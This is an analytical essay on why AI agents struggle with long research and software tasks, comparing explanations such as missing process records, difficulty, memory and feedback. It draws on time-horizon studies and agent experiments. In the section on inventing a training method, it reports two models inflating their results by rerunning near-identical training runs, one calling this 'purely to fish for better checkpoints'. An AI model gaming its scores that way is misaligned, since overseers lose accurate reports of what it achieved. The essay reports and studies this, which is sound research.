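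The 80% horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. If we treat the bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is so short because success falls slowly with task length. An agent that often succeeds at long tasks but also often fails at short ones will have a fairly long 50% horizon and a short 80% one.

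At 50% success, a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's estimate of 2.2 hours. Much of that gap may come from whose time each organization counts. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its own test they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. In its September post, OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time "a human would take". If it meant a researcher who knows the code, 2.2 hours would correspond to 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. METR's measurements could then be right, and Naam would still be right that people shouldn't read them as a forecast of how much of an insider's job AI can do.

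Naam answers three objections in an addendum. One is that the extrapolations rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and may not be the best measure. This probably matters little for the smaller ratios. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, so a measured horizon of a working week implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, which is still 33 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes. But this estimate suggests that 26.7 hours, and therefore the ratio of 133, is too high.

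Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. It reports that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. But as The Rundown AI explains, "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. Nobody can convert that share into a time horizon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides some evidence against a large lead. Hong tried six models, including the best public ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

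The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, is the most serious for a comparison at 80%. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. If 15% of delegated tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Benchmark designers usually remove such tasks. The objection matters much less at 50%, since if 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent that succeeded at 46% of all tasks would have succeeded at 54% of the possible ones. Recognizing that a task can't be done is also part of research, so leaving these tasks out would make an agent look more useful than it is.

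### Inventing a training method

Delegated tasks start from somebody else's idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to find their own. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors (GPUs) and no internet access. To beat a strong existing method, each had to think of a new one, write the code, run the experiments and keep improving the result.

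On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training. At similar training times, and counting only improvements within the rules, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying methods it already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. The transcripts show that both had identified this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). The models are unlikely to have learned this habit from published papers, since authors who do it rarely admit it. Training on automatically scored tasks could easily encourage it.

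The agents had a number to improve, so a shortage of feedback during the task isn't a good explanation for their poor results. But each measurement required a training run, and some of the variation was noise, so the feedback was much slower and less clear than a failed software test.

Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but didn't match the original result. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. This failure fits the missing-process argument well, because a reader whose first attempt fails can't tell from the finished paper whether the cause is a bug, a poor setting or a weak method. Human researchers have the same trouble reproducing published results, though they can write to the authors.

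### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the automatic score. Steve Newman, who wrote *Process vs. Product*, is a co-author. The team gave agents the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. One was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data has stopped resembling the data a model learned from.

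For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 of model use and a separate allowance of GPU time to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and found out why four rented GPU machines kept crashing. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

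The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began in testing, where the agents used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped ambitious ideas after one weak result. The agent working on personas planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on the first method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this inference "a huge leap".

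Both agents backtracked in small ways, by rerunning experiments and adding checks. Neither abandoned its whole approach and started over, although each could have launched a copy of itself with no memory of the failed attempts. Each spent less than half of its budget for model use.

The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

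The public record of peer review may have taught agents to respond this way. Several AI conferences publish reviews along with the authors' replies, which typically add experiments and qualifications. Authors who decide that the reviewers are right and start over don't post a reply saying so. A model that learned from this record would have seen many examples of defending a paper and very few of giving one up. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Practice on short tasks could also produce agents that repair small faults but never restart a project.

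They suggest that a different gap in the training data explains the unspent budgets. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it learned how long work takes from people, who can't work that fast. Recording more human work would not close this gap.

The study has clear limits. It covers two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit something, which may be why one of them turned its failure into a negative result. The core team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. Sol found a real dataset to work with, but it mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all \$3,000 in just over two days. All of these models are older than the best ones available by November.

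### Judging research ideas

If poor judgment is what holds agents back, it should also show up in tasks that take only minutes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already labeled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, newer models did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs, so even the best model may have had no skill at this.

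Task length can't explain these results, but missing records might. Researchers publish the proposals they carried out, but rarely the ones they rejected or their reasons for rejecting them. Scarce feedback might also explain the results. It can take a year to find out whether a proposal was good, and the experts' rate of agreement suggests that their labels would be a noisy training signal.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models with whole research communities. Agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers that people in the same field published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into concrete approaches. In a blinded expert review, the proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.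 Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so the agents don't seem to have found good ideas that people had overlooked.

This agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues found: their agents started with sensible hypotheses and then tested them badly. But comparing agents' proposals with published papers favors people, because a published paper comes after months of experiments, during which the researchers probably dropped or changed ideas that failed. Some of the gap in expected success may reflect this filtering, which the agents' proposals had not gone through, rather than better judgment at the start. A fairer test would use the plans human researchers wrote before they began, but hardly anyone publishes those.

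### Ten thousand agents and a checkable proof

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked about 100 years in total.

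This result counts against the idea that missing process records are the main obstacle to long research. Published proofs show less of the search behind them than most scientific writing does, while machine learning papers tend to report several variants of a method and how each one did. If the missing search were the main obstacle, agents should be worse at mathematics research than at machine learning research, but by late 2026 they were much better at it. The feedback explanation correctly predicts that agents do better in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, but no program can tell whether a paper on personas has answered its question.

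The Navier–Stokes problem also came with an exact statement of what would count as a solution, so the agents didn't have to decide what was worth proving. It is unclear who chose the approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the judgment that the agents lacked in the other studies.

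A comparison within machine learning avoids some of these differences. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a set of 21 long tasks. Agents choose their own data, model design and training method, but they are scored on a test of the model they submit. They had \$10, \$50 or \$200 to spend on each task, and the stronger agents reliably did better with more money. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score, and they left most of their money unspent and didn't make good use of extra time. FrontierML's tasks are also much shorter, at 12 hours, so the score may not be the only reason for the difference.

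Errors in mathematics can also come to light quickly, whereas unrepresentative data in a machine-learning paper can go unnoticed for years. The Rundown AI reports that on October 6 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

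The missing-process argument explains how agents fail better than it explains which fields they fail in. It fits Fable 5.1 giving up on SDPO after a few bad results, and the agents that answered every rejection with another caveat. Poor judgment about when to give up matters less when a computer can recognize a correct answer, such as a proof. Thousands of agents can then follow poor leads, as long as one succeeds. Ten thousand papers on the personas question would be of little use, because somebody would have to read them all to find the good one.

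## Other explanations for weak performance on long tasks

An agent that gives up on a method after a few bad runs may never have been trained on accounts of researchers who persisted. It may also have lacked the skill, the memory or the tendency to continue. Several other explanations account for many of the same failures as the missing-process argument, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different results.

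### Difficulty and know-how

Models may do worse on long tasks mainly because those tasks tend to be harder in other ways, rather than because they are long. A job that takes a programmer one minute may be a ten-line function with an obvious right answer. An eight-hour job usually involves design decisions, and a month-long one may involve finding out what a client wants. Longer jobs also tend to need specialist knowledge, such as cryptographers' tricks that an outsider would struggle to look up. Lacking such knowledge is probably less of a problem on METR's tasks than on jobs in general, since models know a great deal about cryptography and machine learning.

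If agents do poorly on long tasks because they lack judgment or know-how, they should do just as badly on short tasks that need the same skills, and making a task longer without making it harder should not hurt their performance. Under the missing-process argument, agents should get worse as a task requires more reversals and state-tracking, even if every step is easy.

A task's length doesn't always predict its difficulty. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared results on nine benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, success fell much faster with human time than it did on METR's own tasks. For the rates of decline to match, the hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, but METR estimated 40 minutes for the hard problems and 8 minutes for the easy ones. The hard problems must be harder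 in ways that human time doesn't capture. On questions about videos, success fell slowly as the videos got longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps, because the questions stay the same length.

Difficulty can't fully explain the weak performance, though. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, each addition was as easy as the one before, but accuracy still fell.

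Researchers also have to be careful about what they count as length. An agent may take 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple step, so *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) measures a task by the smallest number of useful actions a perfect agent would need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80, and a researcher who counts all 80 will mistake the effect of the errors for an effect of length.

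### Memory and the newcomer test

A person three weeks into a project knows it far better than on the first day. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns about a project has to fit in its context window or in notes it leaves itself. It has probably had little practice taking such notes, because most of its attempts at tasks in training fit in a single window. On this view, an agent trained on a complete record of every past software project would still fail in the third week of a new one.

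Some skeptics of language models have proposed a test to predict which projects models will be able to handle. Suppose a company replaces the person doing a project halfway through with a capable generalist who has never seen it. If the newcomer can read the notes, talk briefly to the predecessor and carry on smoothly, the skeptics expect models to manage such projects eventually, however long they are. But if the project depends on many interlocking facts and ideas that the first person built up along the way, and that aren't on the internet, they expect models to struggle, perhaps permanently. People absorb such knowledge slowly, but over months they can absorb an enormous amount of it.

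This explanation and the missing-process argument imply that different tasks should be hard. A project with dozens of failed experiments and excellent notes passes the newcomer test, but it should still be hard for a model that has rarely seen anyone recover from failure. Updating a billing system that only one employee understands fails the newcomer test, even though it may involve few reversals.

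One comparison in OpenAI's internal results favors the newcomer test. The company's agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for serving models, and neither missing records nor a shortage of feedback explains the gap well. A newcomer could probably take over the monitoring with a page of notes, but would have to learn how the serving system works before changing its code. This is only one comparison, though, and the two kinds of work differ in other ways.

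METR's time horizons provide little evidence about the test, because METR times people who are new to each project. Every task is therefore one that a newcomer can at least start, so the skeptics can accept growth in time horizons to a working week without changing their minds.

The test also has a weakness, because whoever works on the first half has to decide what to write down before knowing what a successor will need. A project that looks easy to hand over in hindsight may have required good judgment about which facts mattered. A model's context window can hold 100,000 words at once, far more than a person can keep in mind, so capacity doesn't obviously explain the difference between people and models.

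If memory is the bottleneck, supplying notes or memory should help a great deal, without any change in the model's training data. There is little direct evidence on this. The lessons that Li and colleagues' agent wrote for itself helped in some setups, but on only seven tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, found many claims by builders that their agents improve from one session to the next, but fewer than a dozen papers on how to check them.

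*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) offers indirect evidence from 108 tasks on ordinary desktop software and websites, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, looking up missing employee details in an old report, and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the June release, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Agents rarely failed at individual actions. They forgot constraints, missed new information, and guessed when they could have asked the user, which fits the memory explanation. But they also skipped checks and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors, as the missing-process argument would predict.

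### An inherited disposition

People have read few records of long projects either. A student starting a doctorate has usually never finished a piece of work lasting years, or seen a day-by-day account of one. Evolution may explain why students can do such work anyway. Human ancestors had to store food for winter and raise children over many years, and those who lost track of distant goals left fewer descendants. People may therefore be born with an instinctive grasp of how to pursue such goals, which education only refines. A model starts with random connection strengths. A vast collection of examples of long-term effort could in principle make up for this, but nobody has one.

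This argument shares the premise that published text leaves out the process, and adds a reason why the omission harms models more than people. Unlike the missing-process explanation, it implies that agents will drift or stop early in every field, even those with good process records and those where each step is easy. It also implies that training that rewards persistence should help more than reading about persistence.

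People's success does seem to fall more gradually with task length. Zhao cites an analysis by Fergus Hamilton that fitted the curve

$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. A $\kappa$ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means that success falls off more slowly on longer tasks. Hamilton found about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If a person and a model both finished one-hour tasks half the time, the person would finish about 22% of eight-hour tasks and the model between 1% and 9%. But the mixture of stronger and weaker people that Ord mentioned could also explain the difference.

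Evidence on persistence is mixed. *UltraHorizon* (2025) gave models unfamiliar environments to explore at length, and found that some submitted their answers too early and others too late. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set length of time on tasks drawn from a pool of 222. OpenAI's Astra kept to the requested time, but Anthropic's Fable did not. Both companies' models were presumably trained on much the same web text, and neither is a product of biological evolution, so the difference probably comes from later training or from the software around the models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko add that an agent can fill the time without continuing to work on the task.

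An agent can also persist at the wrong thing. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to plan a birthday weekend in New York. It spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May and reached the 200-step limit without writing the plan. Overall, though, raising the limit on hard tasks from 100 steps to 200 increased the share that Opus completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%. Much of the apparent weakness on long tasks at the lower limit came from the test cutting the agent off.

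So models can acquire persistence without inheriting it. Knowing when to stop comparing hotels is harder to learn, and people aren't reliably good at it either, which is one reason companies have deadlines and project managers. I doubt evolution explains much of the remaining gap on tasks like debugging, because an instinct for storing food doesn't help anyone work out which of six failed repairs to undo.

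### Understanding that exists in no text

Long projects often require knowledge that people produce along the way. A company's founders gradually learn what their customers will pay for, and a mathematician may have to invent the concepts that make a proof possible. No text could have contained that knowledge beforehand, whether it was a finished product or a record of the process.

According to the missing-process argument, a model could learn how to build a company or prove a theorem from thousands of records of how others were built or proved. The rival view is that these records would teach it common moves, such as trying a simpler case, but it would still have to discover how the new problem works, which is the essential part. If the rival view is right, agents should do badly on tasks that require such discovery, even after plenty of training on records of it, and do well on long tasks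 that need only familiar ideas.

Invented environments are useful for testing this because their rules can't be in the training text. *UltraHorizon* uses three, including an alien genetics laboratory. But when a model stops exploring too early, it may be unable to work out the rules, or it may not have tried for long enough. The researchers therefore also ran a version with a fixed number of steps, which removes part of that ambiguity.

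The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence that models can produce something new, since no published text contained it. It is weaker evidence that they can build understanding over months, because the agents finished in under four days and may not have found the approach themselves.

### Horizons in different fields

If missing process is the main cause, agents should do best in fields where people record a lot of it. METR's comparison from July 2025 allows a rough check:

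| Kind of task | 50% time horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | length barely predicts success | – |

These figures are rough. For many of the benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some of the human times came from one researcher, Thomas Kwa, working through sample problems.

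Progress has not been fastest in the areas where the most process is recorded. Published contest solutions leave out most of the search for an answer, but the time horizon on one mathematics contest doubled about every three months, among the fastest rates. Driving improved most slowly, although carmakers have huge collections of recorded human driving. Driving is an imperfect comparison because the systems are not language models, one hour on the road seldom depends on the hour before, and recordings of good drivers contain few recoveries from mistakes.

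Ease of checking is a better explanation. It fits mathematics and programming, but not computer use, where agents did poorly even though a program can often check whether they have sent the right email or changed the right setting. In a sample of failures on the original OSWorld, more than 75% involved misplaced mouse clicks. But agents did about as poorly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure, so clicking can't explain everything. Neither recorded process nor ease of checking fits the 2025 computer use results very well.

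The comparison also can't show what happens when checking is hard, since benchmarks are nearly always easy to score. METR found separately that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole and don't rely only on automatic tests. However, models are improving at work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations in about a year.

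According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), public material on professional computer work consists mostly of beginners' tutorials and isolated problems, not complete workflows. The missing-process argument therefore predicts that success will fall especially steeply with task length in this kind of work. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes, and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes 48 times as long.

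This drop is large, but METR's curve for software tasks predicts a slightly larger one. If we set $\beta = 0.6$ and treat every task as having the median length, the first score implies a 50% horizon of about 13 minutes and the second about 20. Success therefore fell no faster with length than it does in software, where far more of the process is public. The calculation is crude because the two tests differ in more than length. It also suggests that the horizon for computer use had doubled roughly every five months from about two minutes in early 2025, but remained far behind the horizon for software.

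*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) covers a much wider range of work, using thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labor market. Newer models matched older ones' success rates on tasks twice as long every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's latest figure. But the failure rate on tasks of a given length took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Together, these figures imply that task length had little effect, since doubling it raised the failure rate by only 6 or 7%, for example from 40% to about 43%. On METR's curve, doubling the length of a task at the 50% horizon raises the failure rate from 50% to 65%.

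Most of this work has no public process record, so the nearly flat relationship between task length and performance counts against the missing-process argument. However, the standard was low, because the workers judged whether the result was minimally sufficient. Also, if many of the tasks end in a document, a model may be able to write it directly, without the trial and error that makes a software project long.

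### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible, and some of the problems they describe make each other worse. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* points out that larger context windows allow longer attempts at a task. A small window therefore limits both what an agent can remember and how long each practice attempt can be.

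Missing know-how and missing process are nearly the same explanation, because much know-how consists of steps that nobody wrote down. The difference is that know-how is specific to a field, so records from one field should help little in another, whereas habits such as backtracking should carry over. The small experiments favor the explanation based on general habits. Training on mathematical web pages rich in backtracking prepared a Llama model for a number game, and practice on chains of school problems helped another model with logic puzzles.

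The stronger versions of these explanations do conflict. If difficulty accounted for everything, models would have no special weakness at long tasks, and the other explanations would be unnecessary. If models can never handle projects that no newcomer could take over, then more records and more practice can't be enough. An agent that completed such a project over several months, without people supplying the understanding, would refute the skeptics' claim.

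A handover experiment could separate several of the explanations. An expert would work on a project for two weeks and keep full notes, then an agent would take over. If the agent finished the project from there but failed when starting from scratch, its main problem would be building up an understanding of the project. If it used the notes well at first but lost track of them as its own work accumulated, memory would be the likelier cause. If it worked competently until one of the expert's early decisions turned out to be wrong, and then added patches instead of revisiting that decision, that would favor the missing-process argument. Another expert should take over from the same notes for comparison, because if that person also failed, the notes or the project itself might be the cause.
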